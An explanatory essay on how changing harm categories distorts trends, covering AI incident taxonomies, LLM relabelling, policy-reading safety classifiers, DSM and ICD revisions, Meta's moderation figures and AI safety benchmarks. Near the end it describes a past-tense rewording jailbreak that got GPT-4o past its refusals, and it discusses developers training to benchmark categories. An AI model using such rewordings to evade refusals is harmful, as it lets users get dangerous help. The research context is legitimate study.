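The AI Incident Database avoids some of these difficulties by not having a single official taxonomy. Its *List of taxonomies* names three that analysts have applied to incidents in the database. CSET's records the kind of harm and the sector where the system was used. "Goals, Methods, and Failures" records what the system was for, which technology it used and how that technology failed. The third, from MIT, records the subject of the risk and whether a human or an AI system caused it. Contributors are responsible for maintaining their own taxonomies.

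With this arrangement, a new taxonomy doesn't overwrite the labels of an old one, and an analyst who dislikes one scheme can use another. But contributors don't always update their taxonomies there. The database's page still describes the MIT taxonomy as having 23 specific domains, while the MIT repository now has 24. Coverage also varies. CSET's first edition, from 2021, covered only about 100 incidents when the database had many more. Incidents with labels from both editions could serve as a double-coded sample, but a ratio between CSET's labels and the "Goals, Methods, and Failures" labels would be meaningless, because CSET's scheme classifies damage and the other classifies technical faults.

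CSET has tried to make changes easier by keeping only part of its framework constant. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a core with four elements: an entity, a harm or potential harm that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Everyone who uses the framework keeps this core and chooses categories to suit their data. An organisation decides what it wants to find out, defines its terms, changes the categories and records what it has done, then tests the result on real incidents and revises it. The suggested categories include "Other" for harms that fit nowhere else, so users can record a new kind of harm there until they have enough cases to define it.

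In their own version for the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase kept the suggested categories of tangible harm, such as physical injury, but recorded only three kinds of intangible harm, leaving out privacy violations and psychological harm. They also added "near miss" for cases where only luck prevented the damage, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear. Since every version shares the same core and documents its changes, an analyst should be able to match categories across versions.

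However, organisations apply even the shared core differently, because each also decides what counts as an AI system. If one includes simple scoring formulas and another includes only generative models, their figures for financial loss will differ even if they define financial loss identically. An analyst can learn from the documentation that definitions differ, but not how much this affects the figures. For instance, CSET counts a scraped knee as physical harm. An analyst comparing its figures with those of an organisation that counts only injuries treated in hospital would know that CSET's definition was broader, but would have to classify some incidents under both definitions to measure the effect.

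MIT's AI Incident Tracker started from CSET's categories. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* had ten types of harm, and the current one has 13 because the tracker has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or their ability to form sound beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and rates every type of harm on a five-point scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One incident can count towards several types.

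### Relabelling the past with a language model

The tracker's method makes it practical to apply a new category to old cases. When WHO changes the ICD, nobody recodes every death since 1950. A language model can reread thousands of incident reports in an afternoon, so even with a small staff the tracker can have figures for psychological harm from years before it had the category. Otherwise, a chart of psychological harm would start in the year the category was added, and readers might think the harm began then.

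But a model can find only what the reports contain. A journalist who covered a wrongful arrest by facial recognition in 2019 may have described the man's night in a cell but never asked about his nightmares afterwards. A journalist writing in 2026, after lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, is more likely to ask. The tracker's "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the arrest would receive the same rating as a case where nobody was upset. Psychological harm could therefore appear to grow because reporters ask about it more, even if the model classifies every article correctly.

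The model also makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository states that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative and check them further. That is a reasonable result, but experts often disagree about intangible harms, so matching them is not a very high standard. A model's mistakes also tend to go in the same direction. If ten annotators each have a slightly different idea of psychological harm, some of their errors cancel out, but a single model that labels every lawsuit as involving "distress" will repeat that error hundreds of times.

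Drift occurs when the classifier's judgements change although the categories don't. The tracker's makers have repeatedly improved their tool after spot checks. This presumably makes the labels more accurate, but if they ran an improved tool only on new incidents, its effect on the labels could be mistaken for a change in the incidents themselves. They can prevent this by running every version on the whole database. Companies that use somebody else's model have less control, because the supplier may update or withdraw it, and then nobody can label incidents with the old version for comparison.

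Maintainers should keep a few hundred cases that experts have labelled carefully and test each new version of the classifier on them. If the old and new versions disagree on many of these cases, the maintainers will know before they publish a trend that the classifier has changed. They should also keep the old labels, since a researcher who used last year's figures may need to reproduce them. With both precautions, relabelling all past cases seems better than leaving a gap, at least for harms that reporters have described consistently.

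### Classifiers that read the rules

Engineers make an ordinary moderation classifier by labelling thousands of examples under a written policy and training a model on them. The model learns the policy only from these examples. If the company decides that instructions for extreme fasting now count as self-harm, it needs new labels and has to retrain the model.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that classify text under a written policy supplied by the developer. The models reason about how the policy applies before giving an answer. To change a category, the developer edits a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI already used a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. When it releases a new product, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting the rules takes less time than retraining a classifier.

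Llama Guard had already done this in part, since its prompt contains the category descriptions. To train version 2 to use those descriptions, Meta took labelled examples and had another model write alternative policies under which the labels would be wrong. A classifier that had only memorised which texts were unsafe would fail on these examples.

OpenAI acknowledges that this flexibility has drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. For some of its recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out conversations that might be relevant and has Safety Reasoner examine only those. This saves money, but if a new rule covers something the small classifier never learned to pick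 out, Safety Reasoner won't examine it.

Test sets also remain tied to the rules under which they were labelled. When OpenAI tested its models on moderation examples it had published in 2022, it used its current policies but had to adapt one because the rules had changed since people labelled the examples. Editing a policy takes minutes, but someone then has to decide how to label several thousand old examples under the new wording.

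Policy-reading classifiers could make double coding much cheaper. A company could run its 10,000 stored chats through the same model with the old definition of self-harm and then the new one, and have a comparability ratio the same day. People would still need to check a sample, because the model may follow one wording better than the other. The company would also have to save the exact policy text, model version and settings with each set of results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says developers can choose between three levels of reasoning effort, and the same model might judge a borderline chat differently at different levels.

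Because of the same convenience, companies will probably change their rules more often and less formally. Retraining a classifier takes planning and usually produces a new version number, while an employee can edit a policy without telling anyone. An outsider who sees a company's self-harm figures fall by a fifth would have no way of knowing about the edit. Companies that publish such figures could fix this by also publishing a dated log of policy changes, which would take little effort.

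### A DSM that keeps changing

American psychiatrists are considering the same trade-off for the DSM. In January 2026, the committee planning the manual's future proposed replacing its printed editions with an online "living document" (Michigan Public, 2026). According to *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), an analysis by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, the committee would invite improvements in regular cycles and judge them by published criteria, instead of saving them for a complete overhaul. The American Psychiatric Association has set no firm date for the new manual.

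In December 2016, the American Psychiatric Association opened a website where people could propose changes to the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5) at any time. PsychiatryOnline's *Process for Updating DSM-5 is Up and Running* (2017) found that the site had received few proposals in its first months, most of them minor. Prolonged grief disorder was later added to the manual through this process. Allowing changes at any time doesn't necessarily produce many of them, though regularly inviting proposals might.

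Frequent updates to the DSM would help patients who have to wait for a new edition before their doctors can use a better diagnosis, but researchers would have to work with changing criteria. MDLinx's *The DSM is getting a makeover* (2026) quotes a therapist on Reddit who predicted that studies would appear "back to back using two different criteria sets", because one began recruiting patients before a change and the other after it. The therapist also pointed out that dates on old records are useful. A doctor who sees an Asperger's diagnosis from 1999 knows which edition was in use, whereas a patient who remembers only that she was diagnosed in 2026 may not know whether this was before or after a change in July. Insurers could make matters worse by adopting the new wording later than doctors do.

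The objection is sound, although a Reddit comment is weak evidence. A drug trial that recruits patients for three years could span three versions of the manual. The researchers could keep their original criteria for consistency, but by the end of the trial their patients would differ slightly from those doctors were then diagnosing. Anyone who later combined 20 such trials would have to work out which version each one used and whether the differences mattered. Fixed annual revision dates and a version number on every diagnosis would make this manageable, and the association could publish a comparability ratio for each change.

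Those ratios would be harder to obtain than the ones for causes of death, because clinicians would have to interview patients twice, as in the fifth edition's field trials, instead of rereading a document. Doing that for every update would be too expensive. Recording each symptom separately is cheaper. A researcher who noted that a patient slept badly, ate little and felt worthless for three weeks can often work out whether she meets a later version's criteria for depression, but would have to find her and ask again if they had recorded only "major depression".

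## What a revision does to measured rates and scores

Most people who use harm statistics never see a comparability ratio, so when a line on a chart jumps or two models change places in a ranking, they have to guess how much of the change comes from new definitions.

### Opioid stays in American hospitals

American hospitals switched to ICD-10 codes on 1 October 2015, during an opioid epidemic. The number of available diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to 68,000. Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays*, counted opioid-related stays in 14 states, which had about 26% of the country's acute hospital stays. Before the switch, the number of these stays grew by an average of 5.0% a quarter. In the quarter of the switch it rose by 14.1%, from 53,422 to 60,936, and afterwards growth fell to 3.5%.

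| Type of opioid diagnosis | Change in the quarter of the switch |
|---|---|
| Any | +14.1% |
| Adverse effects of opioids used as treatment | +63.2% |
| Dependence | +5.6% |
| Poisoning | −12.4% |
| Abuse | −21.1% |

ICD-10 had new codes for "opioid use, unspecified", with no equivalent in the old system. In that first quarter, 4,041 stays carried one of these codes, equal to 53.8% of the increase of 7,514. Heslin and colleagues suggest that the new codes captured patients who were missed under the old ones, since coders could now record opioid use without more specific information. That is plausible, but some of the 4,041 may not have been additional patients. Stays for abuse fell by a fifth in the same quarter, and some of those patients may have been recorded under the vaguer codes instead. Double coding would show how many were, but the study compares different quarters, each coded once.

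Forty states had "Good Samaritan" laws, which protect people who call for help when someone overdoses. An analyst evaluating one of these laws by comparing poisonings before and after the autumn of 2015 might have credited it with a 12.4% fall that came mostly from the change in coding. A single national correction wouldn't solve the problem, because hospital stays for poisoning rose by 22.0% among patients aged 65 and over while they fell in every younger group.

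*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* reports that in 12 states the measured rates of brain injuries and firearm injuries among younger adults rose with the switch to the new codes, while some other rates fell. Heslin and colleagues advise analysts to mark the switch with a vertical line on every chart or to report the two periods separately.

### Meta's figures after January 2025

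Hospitals presumably treated the same patients after they changed their codes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed both its rules and its enforcement in January 2025, so it is harder to separate their effects on the company's figures.

Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, particularly on immigration, gender and sexuality. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* lists statements that Meta now allows, including "gay people are sinners" and "immigrants are criminals". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes in enforcement. The company now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold for removals by others.

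Meta publishes two main measures for each category. "Content actioned" is the number of items it removed or otherwise acted on. "Prevalence" is the share of views that went to violating content, which reviewers estimate by labelling a sample.

The number of hateful items Facebook took action on fell from about 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures that an Australian royal commission examined and Information Age reported. Both changes would lower this number. Meta's global director of core policy told the commission that he didn't know whether the switch to user reports explained the whole fall.

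The two changes should push prevalence in opposite directions. Leaving more hateful posts up raises it because more people see them, while classing fewer posts as hateful lowers it even if people see the same posts as before. Meta reported that prevalence had stayed about the same for most types of violation, and presented this as a sign that it could remove less without allowing more harm. For hateful conduct, steady prevalence could also mean that the two effects had cancelled out.

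SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the new definitions make the 2025 figures hard to compare with earlier ones, which is true for hateful conduct. It also says that Meta's prevalence figures are too low because the company's systems now catch less. This is less convincing, because reviewers estimate prevalence from samples of what people saw, which can include posts that the filters missed.

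Violent and graphic content is a useful comparison because a rule change about immigration and gender should hardly affect it. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the next quarter. It rose again in the second quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that increase to the changes made to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, though Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Weaker enforcement therefore did let more through in a category whose rules had stayed much the same, which is a reason to suspect that it affected hate too.

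Meta could separate the effects of its rule changes from those of its enforcement changes by comparing groups. Its rules still restrict attacks on people for their religion, so a rise in antisemitic posts would point to enforcement. A rise in anti-gay posts could come from either, because the rules on gay people changed as well. But The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* reports that Meta doesn't track hateful conduct by the group it targets. Meta could also label a sample of posts from December 2024 under both the old and new rules, then publish the ratio of violations.

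Another option is to apply one set of rules to both periods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that is very critical of Meta, did this for comments on the Facebook pages of 100 members of Congress. According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the group used an AI system to find comments from the six months before and after the changes that probably broke Meta's current rules. The counts below come from Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, which also reports that total comments grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million as Meta began recommending more political content. The last column adjusts for that growth.

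| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times as many | Up 66% |
| Hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | At least 4.3 times as many | Up at least 71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times as many | No change |

The number of threats quadrupled, as the headlines reported, but the share of comments that were threats rose by only about two-thirds, and the share that were bullying didn't rise. The number matters more to a congresswoman who receives four times as many death threats, but the share is a better measure of Meta's moderation. Some of the rise in that share may still reflect angrier politics, since the second period began just as a new president took office. The AI system was also only about 79% accurate.

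The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports Meta's reply that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both this and the campaigners' findings can be true, because Meta's figure covers all its users, not only people commenting on politicians, and uses the new rules. Those rules took effect in the first days of January, so a comparison within 2025 leaves out the effect of introducing them.

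Labelling can change even when the rules stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase", from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, after the company improved its reviewers' training. Meta had reported a similar apparent rise two quarters earlier. Meta deserves credit for disclosing these breaks, though both made its figures look worse. Its first report after the January changes had no such warning about the looser hate rules, which would have made its figures look better.

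The company also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence. Its next report showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which the company attributed to AI closing gaps in enforcement. Better enforcement may explain the fall, but if AI also labelled the samples, some of it could come from the change in how prevalence was measured.

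### Who kept an autism diagnosis

A revision can also change who qualifies for a category, which matters more to the people concerned than a change in the measured rate. In 2013 the DSM's fifth edition merged Asperger's disorder and several related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. Under the fourth edition, a person could qualify for Asperger's with two kinds of social difficulty and one kind of restricted or repetitive behaviour. The new diagnosis requires difficulties in all three listed areas of social communication and at least two of four kinds of repetitive behaviour. A man with an all-consuming interest in railway timetables but no other repetitive behaviour could therefore have qualified for Asperger's but not for autism spectrum disorder.

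Researchers' estimates of how many people would lose their diagnosis varied widely. In 2012 James McPartland and colleagues applied draft criteria to the records of 657 people with autism or a related diagnosis. About 61% qualified, but only 25% of those with Asperger's did. Later that year Marisela Huerta and colleagues did the same for 4,453 children and found that 91% qualified. When Kristine Kulage and colleagues pooled 14 studies in 2014, they estimated that diagnoses would fall by 31%.

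Much of the disagreement came from the records. McPartland's team used roughly 20-year-old checklists from a trial for the fourth edition, which were not designed to capture everything in the new criteria. The fifth edition had added unusual reactions to sounds, textures and other sensations, for example, and a patient could fail the new criteria because nobody had asked about these in enough detail. Huerta's team had long, structured interviews with parents, which left fewer gaps. But nearly half of its comparison group, children with other diagnoses, met the new autism criteria too. The mix of patients also mattered, since a sample with many mild cases was bound to lose more patients under the new criteria.

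A note in the final manual says that anyone with a "well-established" diagnosis of autism, Asperger's or the related catch-all category should receive the new diagnosis. The CDC, which monitors autism among eight-year-olds, classified the children in its 2014 data under both editions. It found that 4,658 met the old definition and 4,498 met the new one, a comparability ratio of 0.97. But 681 of the 4,498 qualified only because the note accepts an earlier diagnosis; their records didn't contain enough evidence of the behaviour that the new criteria require. Without them, the ratio would have been 0.82.

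The note protected people who might otherwise have lost therapy or help at school. It also means that two adults with identical symptoms can have different diagnoses because one saw a doctor in 2012 and the other in 2014. The note made the break in the statistics gradual instead of sudden, since the protected group makes up less of the total each year. None of this is visible in the CDC's headline estimate, which rose from one child in 59 in 2014 to one in 31 in 2022 as more children were assessed and awareness grew.

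AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has the opposite rule. Once a version is superseded, companies that publish results from it must label them "obsolete" and tell readers not to base safety decisions on them. The rule is reasonable because a company can rerun 12,000 prompts far more easily than a patient can get a new assessment.

A system's AILuminate grade can drop even without a new version of the benchmark. Apart from the top grade, which has a fixed threshold, the grades depend on a reference score taken from the two best small, openly available models, which Ghosh and colleagues expect to improve. If a chatbot gives violating responses to 1.2% of prompts and the reference score is 1.0%, it has 1.2 times the reference score and earns "Good". If the reference score then falls to 0.6%, the chatbot has twice the reference score and drops to "Fair", although its answers haven't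 changed. This is deliberate, because MLCommons wants expectations to rise over time, but a customer who sees only the grades might think the chatbot had become more dangerous.

### How new categories change a ranking

Many benchmarks average a model's results across categories, so splitting a category gives its subject more weight. Suppose two models take a test with two equally weighted categories, and the makers then split the first in two. That category's subject now makes up two thirds of each model's score instead of half, so the scores can change even if each model fails at the same rate in both halves as it did in the whole.

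| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first category | 2% | 5% |
| Failures in the second category | 8% | 4% |
| Average before the split | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Average after the split | 4.0% | 4.7% |

B looks safer before the split and A looks safer after it, although the answers from both models are the same. The split raised the weight of the first subject from a half to two-thirds. If *w* is that weight, A's average is 8 − 6*w* and B's is 4 + *w*, so the two are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 57%. A is the better choice for anyone who gives the first subject more weight than that.

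Rankings of causes of death also depend on how finely the categories are divided. In 2015 dementia, including Alzheimer's disease, became the leading cause of death in England and Wales, with 11.6% of deaths. The official ranking lists cancers separately by the part of the body affected. Grouped together, they caused more than a quarter of all deaths and would have ranked first. In the United States, a single code for poisoning by synthetic opioids was split into three in October 2020. *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings* (Casillas, Scholl and colleagues, 2022) found that 76% of emergency visits for these overdoses were coded as involving fentanyl. In a ranking of individual codes, the largest of the three would therefore be about a quarter smaller than the category it replaced.

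AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts for each of its 12 hazards and calculates the overall grade from all the responses together, so each hazard counts for a twelfth. Four of the 12 are kinds of crime (violent, nonviolent, sex-related and child sexual exploitation), and together they make up a third of the grade. Advice on elections, finance, health and law is all in one category, which makes up a twelfth. If MLCommons merged the four crime categories into one with 1,000 prompts, crime would make up a ninth of the grade.

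Weighting all hazards equally is itself a judgement, because it counts a libellous answer as heavily as help with a nerve agent. Any other weighting requires a judgement about how severe each harm is or how often users encounter it. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which is probably the best solution, because a bank can then pay more attention to the grade for financial advice than to the one for sexual content.

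OpenAI's safety reports contain a real case of a changed ranking. OpenAI replaced its older tests of disallowed content with harder ones because the old tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models did so well that further progress was hard to see. A reader comparing old scores with new ones might think that a model had become much less safe. OpenAI avoided this in its GPT-5.1 report by running five models on the same new tests. It gave separate results for 11 established categories and for the two it had just added, mental health and emotional reliance. It published no overall average, but readers can easily calculate one.

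| Model | Average, 11 established categories | Average, all 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 93.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 82.0% | 76.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking ranks first on the established categories, and the October version of GPT-5 Instant ranks fourth. Across all 13 categories, the October version ranks second and GPT-5 Thinking third. A company choosing between these two models would pick a different one depending on whether it used the category list from before or after October 2025.

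Comparisons between OpenAI's reports are less reliable, even for a category that keeps its name. OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50% for emotional reliance in its October report and at 69% in its November report. It doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new test conversations or a different grader. Comparing October's 50% with GPT-5.1 Instant's 94.5% would therefore overstate the improvement.

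### When the category changes what it measures

So far the people and models in a category have stayed the same while somebody redefined it. But the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people who learn how experts have classified them may behave differently as a result, and that the experts then have to revise the category to fit the new behaviour. He called this the "looping effect". It doesn't happen with quarks, which behave the same however physicists classify them.

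Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality. By his account, the few famous patients of around 1970 had two or three personalities each, and a decade later the average was 17. Patients had learned from books and television what the condition looked like, and therapists had learned to look for more personalities. Some clinicians replied that they were only recognising victims of childhood abuse whom their predecessors had missed. Case numbers would rise under either explanation, so they can't show which is right.

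Asperger's shows a milder form of the effect. Many people with the diagnosis called themselves "Aspies", met others online and came to see it as an identity rather than an illness. Some objected when the DSM dropped the name, because they wanted a say in a category that psychiatrists had introduced to describe patients.

With AI, the loop runs mainly through the developer. When a model scores low in a category, engineers collect examples of that harm and train the model on them until the score rises. The benchmark's makers often hoped for this, but the score then becomes a worse guide to how the model handles untested harms, because the developer has given the tested ones special attention.

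MLCommons tries to limit this. It keeps the official prompts and the details of the models that judge the answers secret, and it holds extra prompts in reserve to check whether systems are fitted too closely to the test. Its rules discourage techniques that raise the score without making a system correspondingly safer. For instance, a developer may not analyse the topics in the 12 hazard categories and train its system to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. These measures make it harder to cheat on the 12 hazards, but a developer can still work on those hazards without breaking the rules and neglect hazards outside them.

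Few studies directly compare tested with untested harms. The closest evidence is probably a new category's first results, because developers have had little chance to train for it. In OpenAI's table, the August version of GPT-5 Instant averaged 82% on the established categories but scored 25% on mental health and 69% on emotional reliance. By October, after OpenAI had trained the model on these two subjects, those scores were 94% and 99%. The average for the established categories also rose, to 90%, but the score for users who express an intention to harm themselves stayed at 89%.

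This fits the idea that safety improves most where developers test for it, though two other factors may have widened the gap. OpenAI built all these tests from difficult cases, and the mental health cases may have been harder. It also probably added the two categories because it knew its models did badly on them, so a category picked at random might have shown a smaller gap.

Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found a similar weakness in 2024 by changing the wording of harmful requests but not the harm. They put requests that models usually refuse into the past tense, asking how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when they tried up to 20 rewordings of each. Since safety training can fail to carry over to another tense, it may also fail to carry over to another kind of harm.

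Benchmark makers could measure the gap properly by writing tests for a few harms they haven't announced, running them once on every major model, and comparing the results with those for the published categories. They would need new harms each time, because developers would start training for the old ones as soon as the results came out.
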